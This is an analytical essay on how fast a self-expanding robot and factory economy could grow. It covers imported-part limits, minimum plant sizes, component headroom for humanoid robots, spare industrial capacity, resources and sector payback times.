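Suppose a 100-tonne factory can copy itself in a year. Each copy includes 4 tonnes of imported parts, and 40 tonnes of these parts arrive every year. One factory becomes two, then four, eight and sixteen. In the fifth year the sixteen factories could make sixteen copies, but they have parts for only ten. From then on the total rises by ten a year, to 26, 36 and 46. After ten years there are 76 factories, compared with 1,024 if doubling had continued.

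Storing the parts left over from the early years helps only a little, because ten years of deliveries supply only enough parts for 100 copies. Faster copying doesn't help, because factories that could copy themselves in a month would reach the limit sooner and then average the same ten copies a year.

If *V* tonnes of imported parts arrive each year, a factory weighs *M* tonnes and its closure by mass is *c*, then

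copies per year ≤ *V* / ((1 − *c*)*M*).

Raising closure from 96 to 98 per cent doubles the limit to 20 copies a year, which allows one more doubling before growth turns linear. Closure of 99.9 per cent raises the limit to 400 copies a year and allows nine doublings, compared with four at 96 per cent, but only full closure removes the limit.

The other option is to let deliveries grow with the factories. Metzger and colleagues modelled a lunar industry that never makes its own chips, and found that the mass of chips that had to be sent from Earth grew exponentially. They judged that launching even something as light as chips would become too expensive within a few decades, so their plan requires full closure.

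On Earth the factories can trade some of their output for imported parts. Suppose each factory makes 100 tonnes of machinery a year and can exchange 10 tonnes of it for one tonne of parts. A copy then takes 136 tonnes of machinery: 96 for its own structure and 40 to exchange for four tonnes of imported parts. If new factories start work at once, their number grows at a rate of 100/136, or 0.74 a year, and doubles in about eleven months. Growth is exponential again because the factories can buy more parts as their output rises.

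The doubling time depends heavily on the price of imported parts. If a tonne of them traded for 100 tonnes of machinery, a copy would take 496 tonnes and the doubling time would be 3.4 years. Closure by mass is 96 per cent at either price, so closure by value is the better guide to growth for a core that trades.

The factories can trade on these terms only while they are a small customer. Their purchases double each time they do, until they need most of the world's chips. The price of chips then rises, while the price of machinery falls because the factories are selling so much of it. To keep the old doubling time, the chip makers and their suppliers have to expand as fast as the factories do, which makes them part of the core, whoever owns them. Even if the outside market were 40,000 tonnes a year instead of 40, the factories could double only ten more times before this happened.

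Feynman's plan for Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, runs into the same problem. He imagines a thousand Autofacs after one year and a billion two years later. The machines would build their own windmills and steel mills, but each new machine would still need a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, containing its electronics and other non-steel parts. A billion packs weigh a million tonnes, and half of the packs would have to arrive in the last five weeks. Even with only one camera per machine, that half would require 500 million cameras, or about three-quarters of what the world now makes in five weeks. Feynman hopes that mass production will make the packs cheap, but for that to happen, the electronics industry would have to grow along with the Autofacs.

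### Why a chip plant cannot shrink

A core could stop depending on suppliers by making the imported parts itself, but some plants don't work on a small scale. A lathe shrinks well. Feynman makes his machine tools about a fifth of the usual size and expects them to be as accurate relative to their size. Furnaces shrink badly because small batches of molten metal lose heat quickly. A batch of steel one-tenth as wide, deep and high holds a thousandth of the heat but has a hundredth of the surface, so it cools roughly ten times as fast.

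Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible batch of steel is a cubic metre, which is enough for about 100 Autofacs. A mill that made five batches a day could supply 15,000 Autofacs if each reloaded once a month. Each Autofac weighs 50 kilograms, so a group large enough to use all the steel from its own mill would weigh 750 tonnes, not counting the mill.

The NASA group met this problem in its chemical plants. It thought the smallest practical acid-leaching plant would weigh about a tonne, and its 100-tonne lunar factory needed two of 1.25 tonnes each. In a ten-tonne factory, each would have to weigh 125 kilograms. Many other subsystems were also close to the size below which they would need a new design, which was one reason the group chose 100 tonnes.

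Chips are an extreme case. A chip plant needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, as well as many other kinds of precise equipment, very clean rooms and very pure chemicals. A plant that made a thousandth as many chips would still need at least one machine of each kind, and each would have to be just as precise. The smaller plant would therefore cost far more than a thousandth as much, and most of its equipment would stand idle.

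Freitas and Merkle compare several tons of chip-making equipment with the few ounces of chips it produces, a ratio of about 35,000 to one by weight. They think machines that build with single atoms could avoid this imbalance, since a hypothetical arm of four million atoms that placed a million atoms a second could assemble its own mass in four seconds. Older chips are easier to make, but still too hard for a small core. One of Feynman's readers pointed out that even the chips of the 1980s required a couple of dozen exotic, ultra-pure materials, so the Autofacs would have to build a complex chemical industry first.

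Metzger and colleagues would build the lithography machines at one laboratory on the Moon and send chips from there to every other site, rather than put a chip plant in every copy. They point out that industries on Earth also work as networks of specialised plants, none of which reproduces itself. Even so, their model includes 80 tonnes of construction equipment, more than ten times the mass of the first set of machines, to put up dust-free buildings for the electronics plants.

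The best argument for the sceptics' conclusion that a separate core would have to be big is that many plants can't be built below a certain size. If every plant could shrink, a core with ten thousand kinds of product might fit in a warehouse. Because many can't, each added kind of product may require a whole plant, and a small core would use little of its capacity.

However, a core that can trade doesn't need all these plants at the start. Suppose the smallest workable chip plant weighs 10,000 tonnes and makes enough chips for a million tonnes of new machinery a year. A core of 1,000 tonnes that doubles every year would have to build a plant ten times its own weight, and would then use only a thousandth of the plant's output. Buying chips is much better at that stage. After ten doublings, the core weighs about a million tonnes and can use the plant's whole output, and building the plant adds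 only one per cent to the core's mass.

A core can start small if it grows large enough to make each part it lacks before it needs more of that part than suppliers can provide. On the Moon, every purchase has to arrive by rocket, so a core there can't wait long to make its own parts. On Earth, electronics makers already supply billions of devices a year, so a small core could probably keep buying chips through many doublings.

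Minimum plant size matters much less at the scale of a whole economy. In a reply to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that chip plants are a small share of the physical capital a robot economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. Binder also argues that an economy already arranged for growth could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. But a new core in the Australian outback would have no chip plants, and until it was big enough to build one, it would depend on how many chips existing plants could spare.

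## How many doublings can spare capacity supply?

A robot economy can buy an input from existing plants until it needs more than they can spare. When that happens depends on the share of the supply that robots use now, the share they could get if other buyers bought less, and how fast robot production and the supply are growing.

Suppose robot makers use one-thousandth of the world's springs and could get half of them if they paid enough. Their use can then grow 500-fold, so the headroom is 500. If robot production doubles every year and spring production stays the same, springs start to limit robot production after just under nine years, since nine doublings multiply the number of springs needed by 512.

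In general, let *s* be the share of today's supply that robots use and *a* the share they could get. Robot production grows at a continuous rate *g* and the supply grows at *h*. After *t* years, robots need *s*e^(*gt*) of today's supply and can get *a*e^(*ht*). The input binds when the two are equal, which happens at

*t* = ln(*a*/*s*) / (*g* − *h*).

The headroom is *a*/*s*. If the supply is fixed (*h* = 0), the input binds after log₂(*a*/*s*) doublings. If the supply grows at least as fast as robot production, the input never binds.

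If the available supply of an input is a thousand times what robots use at the start, it lasts about ten doublings. Each doubling adds as much demand as there was before it. Robots would use about an eighth of the supply after seven doublings and half after nine, and the tenth would take the rest. With yearly doublings, a buyer in year seven would still find most of the supply unused, three years before it ran out.

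For the same reason, a large mistake about headroom only slightly changes the date when it runs out. If the world makes twice as many springs as estimated, robot makers gain one more doubling. Even a millionfold headroom lasts only 20 doublings. A mistake about the growth rate matters more, because if robot production takes twice as long to double, every date is twice as far away.

### Parts for humanoid robots

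Component figures that Denain and Rivière published in April 2026 let us apply the formula to humanoid robots. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary gearboxes a year, and their reference humanoid has six, so present output would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. The limit is the same for cycloidal reducers, a type common in elbows, because the world makes 2 million a year and each robot has four. The world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so the headroom for both components is about 31, or five doublings.

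The table does the same for other components, assuming supply stays fixed and all of it goes to humanoids. The camera figures are lower bounds.

| Component | Humanoids a year from present world output | Headroom | Doublings | Years, doubling every six months | Years, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 31 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 78 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
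| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 94 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Servo motors | 4.55 million | 284 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Cameras | Over 1 billion | Over 62,500 | 16 | 8 | 16 |

The years are counted from the middle of 2025 because the 16,000 is a total for that year. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach the reducer limit around the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière expect growth to slow. In their scenario, the doubling time lengthens to about nine months and production reaches roughly 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, which would leave a little more than one doubling before that limit. The later rows apply only if robot makers have already overcome the earlier shortages.

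World camera output could supply at least 2,000 times as many humanoids as world reducer output, but that allows only 11 more doublings. By the time cameras ran short, the world would be making a billion humanoids a year. Anyone planning the next five years can therefore ignore cameras, which is consistent with the narrow view. The mechanical parts would run short much closer together. At one doubling every six months, torque sensors, roller screws and servo motors would all run short within 20 months of reducers, which is less time than it takes to build a new factory in most Western countries.

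These dates depend on the supply of reducers. Suppose reducer output doubles every two years, roughly the pace Denain and Rivière treat as a minimum. With robot production doubling every six months, *g* is 1.39 and *h* is 0.35, so reducers bind after 3.3 years instead of 2.5. If supply stays fixed but robot makers can get only half of it, the headroom falls to 16 and reducers bind after 2.0 years.

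The same growth in reducer supply would matter far more if robot production doubled only once a year. It would delay the reducer limit from 5.0 years to 9.9, because the ratio of robot production to reducer supply would grow at only half the rate of robot production itself.

### What the component figures leave out

Denain and Rivière call their limits theoretical maximums because other buyers, including makers of other kinds of robot, will keep buying these parts. Their figures imply that a four-legged robot takes four planetary gearboxes. The world made about 81,000 such robots in 2025, which would have needed 324,000 gearboxes, compared with 96,000 for humanoids. If production of four-legged robots keeps doubling every ten months and humanoid production every six, the two together would need all 3 million gearboxes after about 1.9 years. It is therefore quite realistic that humanoids would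 get only half the supply.

The reference humanoid is also fairly cheap and has simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if most of the industry adopted similar designs, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Tripling it would reduce the headroom by 1.6 doublings, or nine to ten months at the six-month pace. Finger reducers are also much smaller than those in knees and hips, so existing plants might not be able to make enough of them. But warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require such hands, and better software has often made up for simple grippers.

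The count of robots is uncertain too. *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited*, from the market research firm Interact Analysis, puts 2025 production at more than 20,000. Starting from 20,000 removes a third of a doubling from every row of the table, or two months at the six-month pace. The supply figures for motors, screws and sensors are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about their output, and correcting them would add doublings. These uncertainties don't change the dates by much.

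Denain and Rivière also assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the factories. Relying on people doesn't change how many gearboxes the world makes now, but it limits how fast that number can rise. If robots helped build gearbox plants, the supply would grow faster and the limits would be higher.

The figures leave out everything that doesn't go into a robot, which is the most important omission for a self-expanding economy. They cover gearboxes but not the machine tools that cut the gears, or the power stations that run the tools. In the fastest-growing economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery has about 16 times its present share of US output. A robot economy with that mix would need all the machinery the United States now makes once it reached a sixteenth of the size of the present US economy. If it started at a thousandth of the size of the US economy, it would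 reach that point in six doublings. Two doublings later it would need all US construction as well. This is a rough calculation, since it uses today's prices and ignores imports, but it shows how little can be inferred about the whole economy from the 16 doublings of cameras.

### Idle plants

Spare supply can come from idle plants, longer running hours, goods that consumers now buy, or equipment converted from other uses. Official statistics measure idle plant capacity through capacity utilisation, an industry's output as a percentage of what its plants could produce. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) put US industry at 76.9 per cent in September 2026. The rate fell to 76.4 per cent in October, three points below its average since 1972, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Industrial Production Falls 0.4% Despite Factory Gains* (2026). China's statistics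 bureau reported 73.1 per cent for the third quarter, according to the business daily 每日经济新闻's *2026年三季度全国规模以上工业产能利用率为73.1%* (2026).

If US industry raised its capacity utilisation from 76.4 per cent to 100, its output would rise by 31 per cent, or about 0.4 of a doubling. In China the gain would be 37 per cent. An economy that doubled every year would use up either gain in about five months. Even these estimates are optimistic, since US utilisation reached only 85.2 per cent at its peak in 1988–89. Returning to that level would provide two months of growth at the same rate.

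Idle capacity allows a small buyer many more doublings than a large one. If robot makers use a thousandth of an industry's output and nearly a quarter of its capacity is idle, they can increase their purchases about 300-fold, or more than eight doublings, without taking anything from other customers. Supporters of the narrow view have this case in mind. Once robot makers are the main customers, as the broad view assumes, the same idle capacity covers less than half a doubling.

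The averages also hide large differences between industries. The table compares the Federal Reserve's industry figures for June with China's for the third quarter. The two countries define industries slightly differently.

| Industry | Utilisation in the United States | Utilisation in China |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment | 85.8% | 72.9% |
| Machinery | 81.5% | 79.6% (general machinery) |
| Electronics | 75.4% | 80.2% |
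| Motor vehicles | 69.6% | 66.2% |
| Metals | 67.6% | 75.1% (iron and steel) |
| Mining | 87.4% | 69.5% |

In the United States, machinery and electrical equipment, two industries that a robot economy would need most, have less slack than usual. Both were running three to four percentage points above their long-run average utilisation rates. Car plants have far more spare capacity in both the United States and China. Much of China's idle capacity is in industries that make no robot parts. Chinese utilisation fell to a six-year low in the second quarter, mainly because of coal and petrochemicals (Caixin, *China’s Industrial Capacity Use Falls to Six-Year Low as Coal, Chemicals Weaken*, 2026).

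It would also be hard to put all of this capacity to work at once. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED page *Capacity Utilization*, the US estimates measure the most a plant could keep producing on a realistic work schedule, assuming it can get enough inputs. That assumption is reasonable for one industry at a time, but if every factory tried to run at full capacity together, some would probably run short of parts or power.

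The US rates above were published before the Federal Reserve's annual revision of 24 November. The revision cut the growth of manufacturing output since January 2025 from 4 per cent to 2.6 per cent (Chinn 2026, *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant*), so there may be slightly more slack than the rates suggest. In an economy that doubled every year, an error of three percentage points in the rates would change how long the spare capacity lasted by about three weeks.

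Ordinary growth in capacity doesn't add much either. US industrial capacity grew by 1.2 per cent in the year to September. If the supply of an input grew at that rate while robot production doubled every year, spare capacity that would otherwise last five years would last one month longer.

### Longer running hours

Many factories are idle at night and at weekends, and the utilisation figures don't count those hours as slack. *The AI Industrial Explosion* distinguishes four levels of use. The lowest is current use. At "full production", no machine is idle during existing shifts. At the "emergency" level, plants run round-the-clock shifts, as in wartime, and pause only for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The theoretical maximum is 168 hours a week with no pauses. Robots could do maintenance and change tools faster than people, so Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the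 emergency level and the maximum.

A plant that runs 40 hours a week could run at most 4.2 times as long, which is about two doublings. A plant that already runs day and night, as blast furnaces and chip plants generally do, would gain very little.

Longer hours can also raise the growth rate permanently. In the toy economy of machines and energy, suppose every machine runs 16 hours a day instead of eight. Output doubles at once. Every machine, old or new, then makes twice as much per year as before, so the growth rate rises from 0.6 to 1.2 per year and the doubling time falls from fourteen months to seven.

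Suppose instead that the owners find some idle machines in a shed, a third as many as they already use. Putting them to work raises output by a third and keeps the economy about six months ahead of where it would have been, but growth continues at 0.6 as before. Idle plants in today's economy would have the same kind of effect, at least if the robot economy would have kept its own new plants busy anyway.

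Heavier use wears some equipment out sooner. Binder's main calculation assumes that wear depends only on age, which fits buildings and pipelines better than machines with moving parts. If all wear rose in proportion to output, yearly growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower under emergency running and 9 points lower at the theoretical maximum. Both reductions are small compared with the gain from running equipment for more hours.

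### Goods that consumers now buy

Consumers now take four-fifths of American output. If that share went to investment instead, investment would rise fivefold, or by 2.3 doublings. But much of what consumers buy, such as restaurant meals and hospital care, is useless for building factories. Machine tools would be very useful, but consumers buy hardly any, so there are few to divert.

Binder expects investors in a robot boom to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, so consumers would pay more. Idle factories would restart because production was more profitable, bringing spare capacity into use without anyone planning it.

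Even diverting a much larger share of GDP to robots saves only a few years. In a simple calculation, Binder supposes that investors put a fixed share of GDP each year into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13 per cent of GDP, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1 per cent, it takes about twelve. Investing 130 times as much therefore saves about seven years, or about one year for each doubling of the investment.

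The same amount of diverted goods arrives each year, so the robot economy's own growing output soon exceeds it. The share of that output that the owners reinvest, by contrast, has a lasting effect on growth. Binder calculates that an economy able to double in about a year would take 20 months if it reinvested only half of its output.

### Converted equipment

Car factories are the obvious plants to convert. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, while a car factory makes about 0.1 cars, so a converted plant might make nearly as many humanoids as it once made cars. The humanoid estimate is shaky because it comes from a single factory, Agility's RoboFab, and assumes that the plant will reach 60 per cent of its target of 10,000 robots a year. RoboFab now makes between 150 and 500 a year.

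Refitting a car assembly plant in the United States takes six to ten months. Ford needed eight to ten months to switch its Louisville plant to electric vehicles. In China, where a new factory can take as little as six to nine months to build, converting an existing one would save hardly any time.

Assembly space leaves plenty of room for growth, although the factories would still need a supply of gearboxes. Making ten million humanoids a year, more than nine doublings from the 2025 level, would take about 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

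Binder also tested conversion across the whole economy, using a version of the US transition model in which a planner can dismantle any industry's buildings and equipment and reuse some fraction of the components elsewhere. Without any reuse, electricity output takes about 2.4 years to double with all plants running around the clock. Reusing even an unrealistically high fraction of the components shortens that by at most a few months.

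The gain is so small for two reasons. Most existing equipment is used to make things that people need, so the planner can't take it without lowering living standards. And most of what could be spared is housing and similar property, which can't be used to build factories. Letting households put off buying cars, appliances and other durable goods makes almost no difference either, because these are less than 2 per cent of consumption.

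The first reason depends on the model's assumption that consumption never falls below its present level. A government at war could ration consumer goods and free more equipment than Binder allows. The test also measures progress by electricity, and a car factory is much easier to turn into a robot factory than into a power station. Conversion could therefore produce many robots early on but do little to speed up the first doubling of the power supply.

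## Which inputs would run short first?

The first shortages would probably be in small, specialised parts such as the precision reducers in robot joints, because robots already use a noticeable share of a fairly small supply. These shortages are usually easy to relieve. A shortage of electricity would be harder to relieve. A young robot industry would barely affect the power supply, but a large one would need far more power, and providing it takes more equipment than providing almost any other input.

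An input runs short sooner if its supply is slow to grow. This can happen because existing plants are at capacity, the input is produced only as a by-product, construction takes years, or few people know how to make it.

### Why supply responds slowly

A factory with idle machines can fill a large new order by running them, but one already at capacity can only raise its price until some customers give up. Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar (2020), in *Convex Supply Curves*, measured this difference in American industry using increases in demand unrelated to an industry's own costs, such as those caused by growth in foreign countries' imports, expansion by large customers or a fall in the dollar. Industries close to capacity raised their prices six times as much as those with a lot of idle capacity, and expanded output half as much.

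When an industry has plenty of idle capacity, buyers can get 10 per cent more output at almost the same price. For the same increase, the price has to rise by about 3 per cent at the median rate of capacity utilisation, and by 4.5 to 6 per cent at high rates. The supply elasticity therefore falls from about 3.3 at the median to about 2 near capacity.

Those small price rises reflect ordinary swings in demand. In the model that Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar use, each firm chooses its capacity in advance and can't exceed it until it has invested in more. As more of an industry's plants fill up, its output responds less to price, so we can't assume that a 60 per cent price rise would double output. A robot boom would probably push up the prices of machine tools and transformers, whose American makers are already busier than usual, well before it raised the price of car bodies.

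The supply of some materials responds weakly to their price, even when producers have enough capacity. Miners extract almost all cobalt from copper and nickel ores, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out, so the supply of cobalt depends on the demand for copper and nickel. If a copper mine gets 5 per cent of its revenue from cobalt and the price of cobalt doubles, the mine's revenue rises by only 5 per cent, so it has little reason to dig much faster. There is plenty of cobalt in the ground, with reserves of about 38 years at the present rate of mining.

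By-products would run short mainly in the early years. If robot makers wanted ten times as much cobalt while copper and nickel mining stayed the same, they couldn't get it. But in an economy where copper and nickel mining double every year, cobalt supply doubles too.

Dysprosium, which makes up 2 to 4 per cent of the strong magnets that motors use at high temperatures, is harder to scale because it occurs mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions. To get enough of it, mining companies would have to process 50 to 100 times its mass in rare earths and stockpile or discard the surplus. This would be wasteful but possible, so dysprosium would become expensive but remain obtainable.

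Long building times delay supply no matter how high the price goes. Mines take much longer to open than factories. One critic of fast-growth estimates cited averages of more than ten years for exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. A defender of the estimates replied that a three-year building time doesn't limit mining to one doubling every three years. If everything else doubles every year, mining companies can multiply their capacity by eight every three years. That is right once an economy has been growing for a while, provided that the companies start three years ahead. It doesn't help in the first three years, when the only new mines are those already under construction.

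Waiting also slows steady growth, because equipment under construction produces nothing. The toy economy of machines and energy grew at 0.6 a year when new machines started work at once. If each machine has to wait τ years before it starts, the stock of machines grows only as fast as the economy of τ years ago could supply them, and the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = 0.6e^(−*g*τ).

With a wait of one year, growth falls to 0.40. Robots working around the clock could shorten many waits, but the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists several steps that physically require a minimum time: furnace linings and concrete have to cure, and a new chip plant needs time to raise its yield, the share of its chips that work.

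Chipmaking is also the clearest case of scarce process knowledge. According to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a chip goes through thousands of steps that affect one another in ways nobody fully understands. A fault might come from contamination, a machine drifting out of adjustment or a slightly different batch of material. Even a perfect analyst would have to run real wafers through the plant to find the cause. More plants can run more tests at once, but an engineer who needs the result of one test to design the next still has to wait for it.

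### Small parts and large systems

Reducers are the nearest limit on humanoid production, but Denain and Rivière expect the supply of reducers to respond fairly well to demand. Makers work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Chinese firms are already entering the market, accepting lower profit margins than the Japanese incumbents and working close to their suppliers and customers.

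On current expansion plans, reducer output would at least double by 2028 and reach four times its present level by 2030, enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If robots suddenly became useful for most manual work, Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They think reducers might still limit robot production at that point, but at a much higher level.

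If humanoid production kept doubling every six months from its 2025 level, it would reach about 16 million robots in 2030, slightly more than even the fastest expansion of reducer production could support. If it doubled once a year, it would reach about 500,000. Today's reducer plants could just about supply that many robots if nobody else bought reducers. The current expansion plans would more than meet that demand.

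Reducer plants are a tiny part of the economy. Suppose they make up a thousandth of its capital, while power stations and the grid make up a fifth. Making ten times as many reducers would require new plants worth 0.9 per cent of the existing capital, while doubling the power supply would require 20 per cent. Reducers might run short years before power, but fixing that shortage would take far less of what the economy can build.

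A modest share of national investment can double an industry as small as machinery, but not one as large as electricity. Utilities therefore take much longer than machinery to double in Binder's transition model, even though machinery has to grow far more in the end.

But a small input is not always easy to expand. The world produces 7 to 8 tonnes of iridium a year, and one type of hydrogen plant needs about 400 kilograms of it per gigawatt. The whole supply would be enough for about 19 gigawatts of these plants a year. Spare factory equipment would not raise that limit quickly, although other types of hydrogen plant use no iridium. How hard an input is to expand depends on what limits it, and a shortage of ore or know-how can last longer than a shortage of factories.

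### Ores and oil

As the economy keeps doubling, miners have to use worse deposits, but this slows growth only slightly. Copper is the bulk metal most affected. Average ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. If the economy grew tenfold, ore would contain about 0.15 per cent, and each tonne of copper would require about 3.3 times as much rock and equipment. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, much of the copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

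Mining, however, makes up only about 4 per cent of the supply chain for investment, and a fast-growing economy mostly needs iron, which is abundant. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that worse ores would lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. That would add about a week to a doubling time of ten and a half months, and switching to more plentiful materials, which the estimate ignores, would reduce the delay.

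Oil is a much bigger problem. Producers could recover about 1,500 billion more barrels with current technology. Doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion of them, counting the fuel used during construction. A fivefold increase would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than producers could recover. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal for longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

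The oil shortage would therefore push the economy towards electricity, which takes more equipment to supply. At projected 2030 costs, an all-solar grid with four hours of battery storage would lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, raising the doubling time from ten and a half months to eighteen and a half. An all-nuclear grid would allow a rate of 0.50. The solar growth rate is probably too high, since Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage isn't enough for a reliable supply.

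### Sector payback times

Later, in 2026, Binder looked more closely at which industries hold growth back by calculating a payback time for each one. This is how long an industry would need to produce the amount of its own product that goes into building a second industry of the same size. For steel, this amount includes the steel in the new mills, in the machines that make equipment for those mills, and so on back through the supply chain.

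In the toy economy, adding capacity to produce one more unit of energy a year takes 0.67 units of energy, including the energy used to make the machines, so the energy industry's payback time is 0.67 years. The payback time for machines is one year.

An industry can't grow faster than it could if it kept its whole output for its own expansion. Let *x* be the industry's yearly output and *p* its payback time. To grow at rate *g*, it has to add *gx* of capacity a year, which takes *gpx* of its product. This can't be more than *x*, so

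*g* ≤ 1/*p*.

All the industries in the core have to grow at the same rate in the long run, so each industry's payback time limits the whole economy's growth. In the toy economy, energy limits growth to 1.5 a year and machines limit it to 1.0. The actual maximum is lower, at 0.6, because each industry also has to supply the other. The growth rate times an industry's payback time is the share of its output that goes into its own expansion. For energy this is 40 per cent, and the other 60 per cent goes into expanding the machine industry.

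Binder assumes that robots and computers have replaced all workers, that plants run around the clock with realistic pauses, and that firms no longer need offices and other things that serve only people. The maximum growth rate with present technology is therefore higher than the 0.79 above. In the solar version, all electricity comes from large solar farms and replaces fossil fuels throughout the economy.

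| Industry | Payback time, present technology (years) | Limit on yearly growth | Payback time, solar version (years) | Limit on yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.11 | 9.0 | 0.01 | 88.6 |
| Electricity | 0.08 | 12.3 | 1.57 | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 0.08 | 12.6 | 0.08 | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 | 20.1 | 0.05 | 19.0 |
| Computing | 0.03 | 35.8 | 0.03 | 35.6 |
| Maximum for the whole economy | – | 1.15 | – | 0.48 |

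Electricity is the main limit on growth in the solar version of this economy. Its payback time is about nineteen months, compared with about a month for machine tools. Steelworks and other plants now run on electricity instead of fuel, so building anything takes more electricity, and solar farms need a lot of equipment for the power they supply. At the maximum growth rate of 0.48, about three-quarters of all electricity would go, directly or indirectly, into expanding the electricity supply.

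With present technology, no industry stands out in this way. Even the tightest limit, for oil and gas, is nearly eight times the actual maximum of 1.15. Electricity and machine tools each need only about 9 per cent of their output for their own expansion. Growth is slower than these limits allow because the industries need so much from one another. Power stations need machinery, machinery plants need buildings, and builders need steel. Since a payback time counts only an industry's use of its own product, a long one proves that growth must be slow, but a short one doesn't prove that growth will be fast.

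### What if energy were free?

A more direct test of an input's importance is to remove it from the table and recalculate the growth rate. Binder did this for all energy inputs, assuming present technology. The maximum growth rate rose from 1.15 to only about 1.5 a year, so the doubling time fell from a little over seven months to five and a half. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods then limited growth.

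An unlimited supply of energy would speed up growth by about 30 per cent. Expanding only the input that limits growth has a similar result. It works until another input becomes the limit, and the gain may be modest even if the first input is energy.

The test probably even overstates the strategy's benefit. Free energy ends a shortage, but it also frees all the equipment that would have produced the energy, which was 40 of every 100 machines in the toy economy. Building more energy capacity than the right mix required would have slowed growth.

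The gain would be much larger in the solar version. The two versions differ mostly in how they get their power, so removing energy from the table should leave roughly the same economy in both. Free energy would then raise growth in the solar version from 0.48 to about 1.5, roughly threefold. This is only a rough inference, since Binder doesn't report the calculation, but it suggests that concentrating on one input can raise growth a lot when that input takes up most of the equipment.

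This supports the narrow view better than cheap cameras do. A planner in a solar-powered economy would be right to put most of its effort into lighter panels and cheaper storage. But it would still have to build machine tools and steelworks at the same rate as everything else, and these would limit growth once panels and storage had improved threefold. The inputs that limit growth start with a few robot parts and eventually include most of heavy industry.

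### What the tables hide

These calculations describe broad industries, but the first shortages are likely to be of particular products. The US economy makes millions of products, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* groups into at most 398 industries. The model treats a dollar of any product as interchangeable with a dollar of any other product in the same industry.

Suppose gear makers have spare capacity for 990 plain gears and 10 precision reducers a year, and robot makers need 100 reducers. A table with a single row for gears would show 1,000 available and no shortage, but robot makers would be 90 reducers short.

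No official table has the kind of robot industry Binder needs, so Binder's model uses a blend of existing industries: 40 per cent machinery, 30 per cent electronics, 20 per cent motor vehicles and 10 per cent electrical equipment. This is a sensible way to estimate how much steel and electricity robots would take. But the blend has no separate entry for reducers, roller screws or torque sensors, so the model cannot show the shortage that Denain and Rivière expect first.

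The figures for equipment are coarser still. Official data report the capital that industries own for only about 70 groups, so the model uses the group average for each of its 398 industries. Chipmakers are in the same group as makers of audio equipment, so a chip plant in the model needs as much capital per dollar of sales as a headphone factory, though a real one almost certainly needs more.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also leaves out order backlogs. It measures delays by how long a product takes to make, not how long a customer waits for it. Binder chose this measure because buyers of aircraft, turbines and transformers, who can wait years, spend most of that time in a queue.

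That is the right choice for the long run. Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year, each taking six months to build, and has 300 unfilled orders. A new customer waits three years. If its owners quadruple the factory's capacity, they can clear those orders within a year, and new customers then wait only the six months of manufacturing. But a robot company that wants transformers in the first year has to join the queue or pay somebody for a place in it. Paying gets the company its transformers sooner but doesn't increase the total supply.

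### Do finer tables mean faster growth?

More detailed tables give higher long-run growth rates, though one might expect the extra detail to reveal more obstacles to growth. With an international table of 45 industries, Binder found a maximum growth rate of 0.54 a year for the United States, compared with 0.61 for the table with 398. These two calculations also use different data on capital, which may explain part of the gap. A US table with 71 industries gives 0.57, which fits the pattern.

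A table that groups industries together averages those that can expand quickly with those that can't. Suppose toolmakers need one machine for each unit of yearly output, and jewellers, whose output is equally large, need five. The combined average is three, so toolmaking appears to need three times as much equipment as it does. A finer table lists them separately, and the fast-growing economy can leave out the jewellers.

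Early shortages could still be severe. The long-run calculation allows any mix of industries, so it assumes that the economy already has enough reducer plants, whereas an actual expansion would start with the plants that exist. Each row added to the table is another product whose present capacity might be too small, as reducers might be within the broader category of gears. Finer tables could therefore show faster long-run growth but a slower start.

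Binder's estimates for the early years use the 71-industry table because the calculation takes too long with the 398-industry one. The model is therefore least detailed in the period when a hidden shortage would matter most. It includes the time needed to build up broad industries such as machinery and metals, which is probably most of the delay, but its estimate of four years for the first doubling of electricity does not allow for a missing component.

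### Would advanced chips run short?

Chips are the best-known candidate for a shortage that the tables might miss. A reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* had expected advanced chip production to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. The reader doubted that much higher spending could make up for the long lead times of such a complicated industry. Chips might not limit growth at the first doubling, the reader added, but could easily do so after the fourth.

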